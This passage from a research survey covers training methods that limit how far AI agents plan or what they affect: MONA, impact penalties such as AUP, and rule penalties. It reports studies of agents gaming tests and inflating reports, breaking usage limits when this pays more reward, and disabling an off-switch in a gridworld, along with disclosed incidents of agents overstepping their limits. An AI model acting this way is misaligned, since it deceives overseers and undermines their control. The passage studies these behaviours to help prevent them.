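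There are good reasons not to generalise from this. Both models belong to one family, and the two judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a hypothetical situation, not what it does. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model might write less about pretending to be aligned without having changed more deeply. They also cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the later checkpoints may have been cut off more often before reaching a plan, which could account for some of the decline.

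The wording of a prompt can also matter far more than the stage of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes adding a short instruction to the end of InstrumentalEval's prompts for another model, Qwen3-30B Instruct. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 81.7% when the instruction encouraged it and 2.8% when the instruction discouraged it.

### When breaking a rule earns more

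In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in simulated workplaces with tools, and measured its actions. Each conflict task had a permitted way to reach the basic goal, but at least one forbidden way earned more reward than any permitted one could. The instructions always stated the rule.

In one kind of task, the agent processes jobs on its own computer and by sending requests to an outside service. It may send only a limited number of requests, but nothing enforces the limit, and extra requests can still complete real work. Shen compared the original model with one trained only on the task reward and another that also lost 1 point for any violation during an attempt. Shen tested them on pairs of tasks that differed only in the number of requests allowed.

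| | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that gained from a violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Attempts completed without any violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work under the looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained only on the task reward did become better at the job. With the looser limit, it completed nearly all the work legitimately. But the same training taught it to ignore the tight limit, and a developer who looked only at the amount of work completed would have seen only improvement. This differs from the usual kind of reward hacking because the reward measured the work accurately but left out a condition on how the agent should do it.

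In a second kind of task, language models repaired software and published test reports, and their reward depended on the reports. Training led to the more familiar failure, in which the reported score rose close to its maximum while the models did less actual repair.

Rule-breaking also spread when most training tasks gave no reason for it. Shen mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones in which the extra requests were allowed. When a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the model gained from violations in 19% of restricted attempts, compared with 81% after the same amount of training when all of them did. But the smaller share only delayed the problem, and the rate reached 98% after 128 updates on that mixture.

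The penalty is a bound on the objective, and it did little harm to performance here. Under the looser limit, the penalised model did about 3% less work than the unpenalised one. Under the tight limit the gap was much larger, but much of it came from requests that the unpenalised model had no permission to send. In principle, a penalty works if it exceeds the most that an agent can gain by breaking the rule, but the order of training also mattered. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break rules removed only some of the violations.

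The penalty was easy to apply partly because the simulation recorded every violation without error, which few real workplaces do. Shen also designed the conflict tasks so that breaking the rule would earn more reward, so the results don't show how often ordinary training data contain such conflicts. Shen suspects that some conflicts are unavoidable at scale. Shen didn't have the computing power to repeat the training on larger models, so it is unknown how the effect changes with model size.

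### Cheating without further training

A model can also start breaking rules without any change in its training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all based on released models. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program had to fail it. The instructions prohibited code tailored to particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

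Agents based on a model called gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they worked in teams and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. An automated reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat helped only partly. With the reviewer in place, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the team's records still cheated.

In a comparison relevant to outcome rewards, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. They had not seen any other agent cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a team with no previous work cheated. Telling an agent how the checker works seems to have shifted its aim from following the instructions to passing the check.

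We can't tell from these experiments whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was only 39%. In simulated networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

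Reported incidents show that agents overstep limits outside experiments too. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first reports that OpenAI released under a new disclosure framework. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company classed two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. Shen mentions another incident in which agents trying to solve their tasks crossed OpenAI's intended boundaries and reached the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

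That last case looks like over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working on its assigned task after it should have stopped. The action is instrumental, but it doesn't require a general desire for power. Incident reports also don't show how many agents completed similar tasks without trouble, and they can't be used to separate the effect of outcome training from everything else that shaped the model.

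### Why the results point in different directions

OLMo-3 became less likely to write about instrumental strategies, while Shen's model became more likely to break rules. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is what earns reward. When a program checks only whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, money, influence or protection from shutdown can't improve the score, so the reward doesn't reinforce attempts to gain them. In Shen's simulated workplace, an extra request to the outside service completes another job and earns more reward, so GRPO reinforces whatever led the agent to send it.

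As with the chess program, what the agent can affect matters more than the length of the task. A model can write thousands of tokens of algebra without changing anything outside its answer. If an agent has tools and a shared budget, it can break a rule in one step. Long tasks with many tools give an agent the most opportunities for instrumental actions.

The two studies also tested different things. Shen's main evaluations used tasks like those in training, where breaking the rule had earned reward. InstrumentalEval presents situations unlike those in which OLMo-3 was rewarded, so it tests whether training produced a general tendency. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Running InstrumentalEval on Shen's rule-breaking model would show whether training that rewards rule-breaking also changes how a model writes about shutdown and deception.

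Which result is more relevant to a developer depends on the product. If a model only answers mathematics questions, its training resembles OLMo-3's, but an agent that learns to do office work with real accounts and budgets is much closer to Shen's experiment.

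## What is lost when an agent is trained to look only one step ahead?

Shen's penalty for breaking rules worked because the simulation recorded every violation. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a bound that would still work when nobody can tell that an agent has done something wrong. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the agent myopically but includes in each step's reward an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model.

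### From the whole return to a single step

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return from the present step to the end of the episode. Purely myopic training keeps only its first term, rᵢ, the reward for the present step. MONA maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the present action.

This takes only a small change to the training procedure. The agent attempts the whole task as usual. The procedure then splits the attempt into single steps and adds the approval to each step's reward. It treats each step as a separate episode, so nothing that happens at step 10 can reinforce the action at step 9.

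In the test-case experiment, for example, the score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests would score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the model's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total is then 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the first step is only the 0.09 or 0.08, so training reinforces writing thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are the start of a scheme, as long as it scores them slightly lower.

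Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. An ordinary agent's action affects the next state and, through it, every later one, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and their rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that step.

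Under the theorem, a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its present action look good, even by misleading the overseer. The theorem also concerns only what the objective rewards, and the trained network may behave differently. For example, it might retain long-term schemes from an earlier stage of training.

### Where approval can come from

The overseer may predict an action's consequences when deciding whether to approve it, but must not see the actual outcome. If the approval Aᵢ were the reward that the agent went on to earn, rᵢ + Aᵢ would equal the ordinary return, and the agent would have the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

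Many arrangements lie between these extremes. In the safest one, overseers ask whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans they could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the step would be to the agent, which allows plans that the overseer understands but couldn't execute. An overseer could also set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on the task's outcome. But traders who saw a reward hack coming would bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the first step of the hack without understanding it.

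Simulating the rest of the task causes a similar problem. In one experiment, a second model, kept fixed during training, finished the task after each first step, and the result was used as the approval for that step. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to take first steps that influenced the second model.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's creators, Filan (2025) raises an older objection by the researcher Richard Ngo that overseers who only imagine the future can still be fooled by what they imagine. For example, someone who reads the first paragraph of an AI-written book might foresee that the book will sell well, but not that it will be propaganda, and approve the paragraph.

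Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when an overseer has enough foresight to predict that a scheme will score highly but not enough to see how. An overseer who can't predict the high score won't reward the scheme, and one who understands how the score would come about will disapprove. Lindner agreed but thought an overseer was unlikely to foresee the score without the method. This seems more likely when an agent proposes to hand part of its task to a company or another program, because the overseer may correctly predict that the company will reach its target without knowing how.

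### Better programs from a lower score

In the coding experiment, both training methods used the same rewards and the same language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have solved the problems too well for training to improve it. Ordinary training earned more measured reward but produced worse programs, because the model learned to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote one such test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

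Filan asked why the MONA model hadn't written trivial tests too. The grader was instructed to check that each test was valid and correct, and a trivial test is both. Lindner replied that the grader, itself a language model, probably gave comprehensive tests slightly higher scores anyway, and that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. The team didn't try a grader that scored only correctness. The experiment therefore shows that a slight difference in the overseer's scores can be enough to prevent the hack. If the overseer scored the first step of a hack the same as an honest step, the result would depend on the model's initial tendencies.

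In a simulated loan task, ordinary training produced decisions that depended on applicants' nationality, despite a check meant to prevent this. MONA achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game, with inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating, and their rewards rose when they cooperated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The team suspects that the long episodes and the two agents' simultaneous learning made training too difficult. A distant reward gives an agent a reason to scheme, but the agent still has to discover the scheme during training. A short horizon can therefore only prevent schemes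 that the agent would have learned under ordinary training.

### The camera and the two boxes

Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole in one corner, shows how hacking depends on the horizon. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

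The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Even if the hack takes all 50 steps, the step penalty adds up to only half a point, so an agent that plans for the whole episode has good reason to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for a range of planning horizons. The agent counts the rewards within its horizon plus the approval, which replaces all later rewards. In the main version, the approval exactly equalled the return, under the designer's real aim, of a policy that already did the task as intended. With this approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera, because it counted more of the payoff from doing so.

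To imitate an overseer with poor judgement, the team then added random errors to the approval. A large error can outweigh the small difference in approval between a good move and a bad one, so agents with very short horizons often failed the task. A longer horizon helped because the agent could then take into account the real reward for the first box. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to hack.

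The width of this safe range depends on the hack. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and its horizon could safely be longer when it needed more boxes. A designer rarely knows the length of the shortest hack in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess. The approach also works only when the hack takes longer than the task. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply, so even the shortest horizon would not prevent it.

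Without any approval, the agent could do the task only with a longer horizon, but it hacked less than it did with very inaccurate approval, so having a bad overseer can be worse than having no overseer.

MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. The team started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced that behaviour with the intended one in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

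### With a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) quantified the comparison for neural networks and then replaced the perfect approval with a learned overseer.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer, short training | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its analysis but don't repeat its training. Only the last row comes from a new training run, in which the overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an attempt that would end as intended, and the other estimated the probability that the attempt would end in a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

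The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, while the original runs lasted about a million steps. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. The 11.9% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much imperfect oversight hurts performance. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to hack. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

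The learned overseer also had an advantage that MONA is supposed to do without, because training the second classifier requires somebody who can recognise a hack.

The 99.9% figure needs as much caution, because perfect approval requires a policy that already solves the task, just as the ideal potential in reward shaping does. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent finds the best policy for any task if approval is ideal, meaning that it equals the true value of the best policy. Looking one step ahead therefore needn't make the agent perform worse in itself, and how much the agent loses depends on what the overseer fails to foresee.

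### Can an agent surpass its overseer?

An agent can do better than its overseer, even with imperfect approval. Suppose the approval for an action is the return that a human expert would earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best MONA policy then does at least as well as the expert from every state. For example, a driver might always turn left at a junction and arrive in 50 minutes, when turning right would get them there in 40. An agent that imitates the driver turns left, but a MONA agent turns right and makes a similar comparison at every later junction, so the improvements can add up. The guarantee assumes that the overseer knows how well the expert would do after each action, but real overseers have to guess.

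The MONA team gives Move 37, AlphaGo's baffling move against Lee Sedol, as an example of what an agent trained to look only one step ahead would miss. They think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's value depended on consequences that no expert foresaw.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, considers the move a weak example. In the video of the match, Lee takes it seriously as soon as he returns to the board, and the commentators find it unusual but seem to grasp the idea. Top players might have approved the move even though none would have played it. Filan thinks the opening moves that Go programs introduced are better examples. Some of these look bad until a player has followed the game for about ten more moves. But an overseer who looked ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about 200, could often approve them too.

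Lindner likewise expects agents trained with approval to go well beyond what the overseer could do alone, because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of. He thinks MONA could produce significantly superhuman agents, though perhaps not ones as capable as outcome training could produce with a well-specified reward. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, then measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. Go suits this experiment because its exact rules make it possible to measure how much MONA loses, though they also mean that nobody needs MONA to play Go safely.

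Approval also costs money, since somebody or something has to judge every step. MONA saves some computation because training doesn't carry rewards back through the episode, but Lindner agreed that collecting approval probably costs more. However, he said that in some experiments MONA made good first steps much easier to discover, and the agent then explored from there and needed less data. This partly supports porby's conjecture that bounded objectives are easier to learn, but Lindner gave no figures and didn't separate the effect of the shorter horizon from that of the approval.

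### Tools that pay off later

Looking only one step ahead is especially harmful when an agent must acquire a tool before it can make progress. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies this problem for programs that choose scientific experiments. Many such programs pick the experiment expected to give the most information for its cost. Building a microscope gives no information about a cell, so a program that looks only one step ahead ranks it below any measurement that gives even a little.

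Suppose a scientist wants to answer a yes-or-no question. A crude measurement uses 1 unit of resources and is right 51% of the time. An exact measurement also uses 1 unit, but it requires two tools, which must be built in order and take 3 units each to build. The exact answer therefore takes 7 units in total, while reaching 95% confidence with crude measurements alone takes about 3,300 on average. A one-step planner still chooses the crude measurements, because building the first tool uses resources and brings no benefit within its horizon.

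Looking a fixed number of steps further doesn't solve the problem in general. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed horizon and any factor, however large, there is a problem on which a planner with that horizon incurs more than that factor times the lowest possible cost. A planner with a slightly longer horizon would solve that problem but fail on one that needed more tools. Occasional random choices don't remove the difficulty either, because the useful tool may be among a great many useless ones.

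One experiment compared planners on 100 simulated electronic circuits, with a budget of 30 units each. A planner that estimated the cost of acquiring the necessary tools found the right answer every time, at an average cost of 9.2 units. A rule that chose the most information per unit of cost never built a tool and never reached the required confidence.

The simulations concern planners that choose experiments, and none of the agents was trained by reinforcement learning. Hassoon and Dredze also designed the problems to contain this trap and don't claim that it is common in real science. More importantly for MONA, the theorem doesn't cover planners whose scores give separate credit for future capabilities, and an overseer's approval can give that credit. For example, an overseer who knows what a microscope is for can approve building one. A purely myopic agent would never build it, whereas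 a MONA agent would miss only the tools whose use its overseer can't foresee. This limitation probably matters more in research than in routine office work.

A longer horizon isn't always better. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The one-step agent is lucky, because the action with the best immediate reward also leads to the best result. The two-step agent gives up that reward for an attractive one at the next step, then incurs a large loss just beyond its horizon.

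### Hacks within one step, and when to use MONA

MONA has no effect on single-step hacks. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem, so the team penalised long programs to discourage this. Such a hack is usually easier to spot than one spread over many steps.

The designer also decides what counts as a step. For an agent that uses a computer, a step could be one click or a day's work. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good strategies, but also more room to hack within a step. Lindner told Filan that the best choice is the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a very capable agent, that step might be quite short.

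He also noted that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, since it typically optimises one response at a time. The choice between MONA and ordinary training matters more for agents that work through many steps before anyone evaluates the result.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. They thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking, so it made more sense to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of behaving well.

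The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 weaken the assumption that developers will notice problems quickly, because two critical ones came to light only months later. But nobody has shown that long-horizon reward hacking caused them, so they aren't strong evidence that MONA would have helped.

The lack of realistic experiments is a bigger obstacle. Lindner said the team began with much more complicated coding tasks, but the language models of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work on them. Agents have improved a lot since then. Developers would learn far more from comparing both kinds of training on a useful coding agent, with the same model and budget, than from another gridworld experiment.

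### An agent that cares only about its present episode

A designer can also let an agent plan many steps ahead but make sure nothing outside a closed setting can affect its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe such a design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives no reward for the remaining steps.

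The agent maximises its total reward for the present episode, so it can ask the operator a question now to give a better answer an hour later. Pure one-step training wouldn't reinforce asking that question. But the agent gains nothing by acquiring money or influence outside the room, because by the time it could use them, its rewards for the episode are already fixed.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and the agent asks for this help less often as it learns. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), explains that asking for help sidesteps the problem of exploring safely. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to become far better than its mentor but don't prove this.

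Cohen and colleagues' safety result depends on which model of the world the agent learns. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into having somebody change that number after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this belief as well as the true one. The design penalises models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks the effects of the agent's actions outside the room. Under that assumption, a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that the agent eventually settles on a harmless model.

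Nobody can build this agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. A practical version would also lack much of what companies want from agents, since it couldn't send an email or run software on a customer's computer. It could still write a proof or propose a cancer treatment for people to examine and use.

The operator's judgement remains a weak point, as the overseer's does in MONA. The agent earns reward for a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against the earlier answer, so that operators gradually become better judges. They think people can discover and correct wrong but convincing answers by trial and error. That is reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for a plan that people carry out before they find the mistake.

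## Can side effects be penalised without the agent ceasing to act?

A sealed room limits what an agent can affect, but most agents are useful because they change things in the outside world. An impact penalty lets the agent act but reduces its reward for what it changes. The danger is that the agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

An impact penalty has three parts: a baseline state to compare the world with, a measure of how far the world deviates from it, and a weight β that sets the price of deviation. At each step the agent receives

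(task reward) − β × (deviation from the baseline).

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent making an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would stop it from breaking eggs, however much people wanted the omelette. With a suitable penalty, the agent would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it wouldn't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

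The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the world would no longer match its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Penalising differences from the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted solves this problem, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised at every later step while the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

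Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so that each action is penalised only once. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) described a case where this fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty. The agent should close the door, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase in the earlier example. The never-acted baseline encourages it to do both, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

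The measure of deviation can go wrong too. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. After one irreversible action it cannot, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much less reachable each possible state is than it would be from the baseline, and averages these reductions. The penalty is then larger for pushing a box into a corner than for pushing it along a corridor, because the agent can never get the box out of the corner.

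The future-tasks method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent earns extra reward for still being able to complete possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. On its own, this reward brings back the sushi problem, since a future task might involve the sushi. The method therefore compares the agent with a hypothetical one that has done nothing so far, and counts a future task only to the extent that both could complete it.

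In small gridworlds, the exact version of this method avoided every side effect and did not interfere with the sushi. It ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, a neural network approximation caused about one side effect per episode. An agent with no extra reward caused three, as did an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state.

### Attainable utility preservation

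Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty based on what else the agent could achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which the agent never actually collects. In its simpler form, attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the task reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

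Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight. The original version also divides the penalty by the total the agent could earn after doing nothing, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, and the designer's true goal may be one of them. In a gridworld where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five random rewards were enough for it to do so.

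AUP also penalises gains in ability, which can discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. In another gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling it improves the agent's prospects under almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. When the penalty counted gains as well as losses, an AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone. A version that learned without a model of its environment disabled it, because it compared the effects of its actions only one step ahead.

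Whether a side-effect penalty works depends on its weight. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a shortcut that breaks a vase, for a task reward of 9, or by a longer route, for a task reward of 7. There are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. The shortcut reduces one of them to 0 and leaves the other at 10, an average change of 5. The longer route reduces each to 9, an average change of 1.

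| | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (9 − 5λ) | 7.75 | 4 | −31 |
| Longer route (7 − λ) | 6.75 | 6 | −1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a side-effect penalty weight of λ = 0.25, the robot breaks the vase. At λ = 1 it goes around the vase, and at λ = 8 it stays where it is. Any weight between 0.5 and 7 gives the result the designer wants.

That range of weights can disappear. If the longer route had an average effect of 4, perhaps because it used up most of the battery, it would be worth 7 − 4λ. The shortcut would then be the best option until λ reached 1.8, and above that, doing nothing would be best, so no weight would make the robot take the longer route. In general, a weight can make the agent choose the safe route only if that route earns more reward per unit of measured impact than the harmful one. Here the longer route earns 7/4 = 1.75 per unit and the shortcut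 9/5 = 1.8.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does its job. This is sensible, since an agent usually does nothing when the weight is too high. But in the second version of the example, the robot breaks the vase at the first weight low enough for it to move.

Finishing a task can itself count as a large impact. In the original gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. With the scaled penalty, finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

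### AUP in SafeLife

The *SafeLife* test environments made the problem much harder. They are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in environments this large.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns earned nothing, and the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The only auxiliary reward was the output of a network that learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number. The table compares AUP with the same algorithm trained without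 a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Another agent lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but consistently earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward, because it was penalised for changes it couldn't prevent.

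SafeLife's designers speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of the best possible policies but needn't be true of learned ones. The AUP agent spent its first 1.1 million steps preparing the auxiliary reward, yet on two tasks it caught up with the ordinary agent by the time that agent's reward levelled off. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as reward shaping. If so, the bounded objective was easier to learn in this case, but they didn't test the explanation.

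The results depended on carefully chosen settings. Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, since an agent that faces a high penalty before it has learned the task stops acting. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised them. They tested each agent in the environments where it had trained, eight per agent in the main comparison.

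Researchers have not settled the question since then. A review, *Low impact agency* (2023), concludes that even defining low impact is difficult, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents AUP in almost its original form. Applying AUP to a language model agent would mean estimating how each email or shell command changes what the agent could achieve under other goals, which is far harder than in a gridworld.

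Some side effects can be reduced more simply, without changing the agent's objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study of what agents do when it is unclear whether a request went through. Leading models repeated the request in 56–74% of such episodes, which could mean paying a bill twice. In one comparison, repeats fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system ignore duplicates.

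### Penalising actions that a program can check

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised specific bad actions instead of using a general measure of impact. They had in mind agents that make phone calls for customers. A program can easily detect a call outside business hours, but it can't easily determine whether a conversation is going well.

The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a set of rules that check each action as it happens. If the agent breaks a rule, the penalty applies only to the tokens of that action. If it does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it, those tokens receive a credit. Training standardises the outcome reward and the rule scores separately so that neither outweighs the other.

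Li and Shi tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer. They did five training runs per method and counted destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or a database, as violations.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
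| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between runs. The penalised agent also did more useful work, so it hadn't reduced violations by becoming passive. But both agents failed at nearly everything, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would hurt the performance of an agent that usually succeeds. Li and Shi's agents kept a high success rate with almost no violations in simpler simulated office tasks.

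### The inaction trap

A penalty can fail completely without a reward for the outcome. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, deducting points for faulty proof steps but giving no reward for finished proofs. Success fell to zero in all three runs, a failure they call the inaction trap.

GRPO's scoring can teach an agent to do nothing. If eight attempts all fail and two of them lose a point for breaking a rule, those two score −1.73 and the other six score +0.58. An agent that did nothing gets the same +0.58 as one that worked hard and broke no rules. Since doing nothing is the surest way to avoid a violation, training drifts towards it. The same can happen when there is an outcome reward, if the agent never earns it.

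Li and Shi derive four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress. An agent that loses points for unproductive steps can avoid the loss by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
- Give a credit for the compliant action as well as a penalty for the violation, so that the agent has something to move towards.
- Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action in training, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and that it can't earn the credit by faking compliance.

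The last rule excludes most learned judges. In one experiment, Li and Shi replaced an exact rule with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken the rule. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. With the exact rule, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per episode and solved a third of its tasks, though runs varied widely. With its own judgement, the agent averaged 0.94 violations and solved none of its tasks.

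The rules also have to fit the task. In simulated airline customer service, an agent trained with general rules such as "confirm before calling" learned to avoid risky calls altogether and soon stopped being useful. Rules taken from the airline's procedures removed this problem, but the agent still did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change a customer wanted, and no rule could specify that without specifying the task.

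### When rewarding progress speeds learning

The same system can reward progress as well as compliance. If O is the outcome reward, Φ the measure of progress and β its weight, the variance of the rewards within a group is

Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

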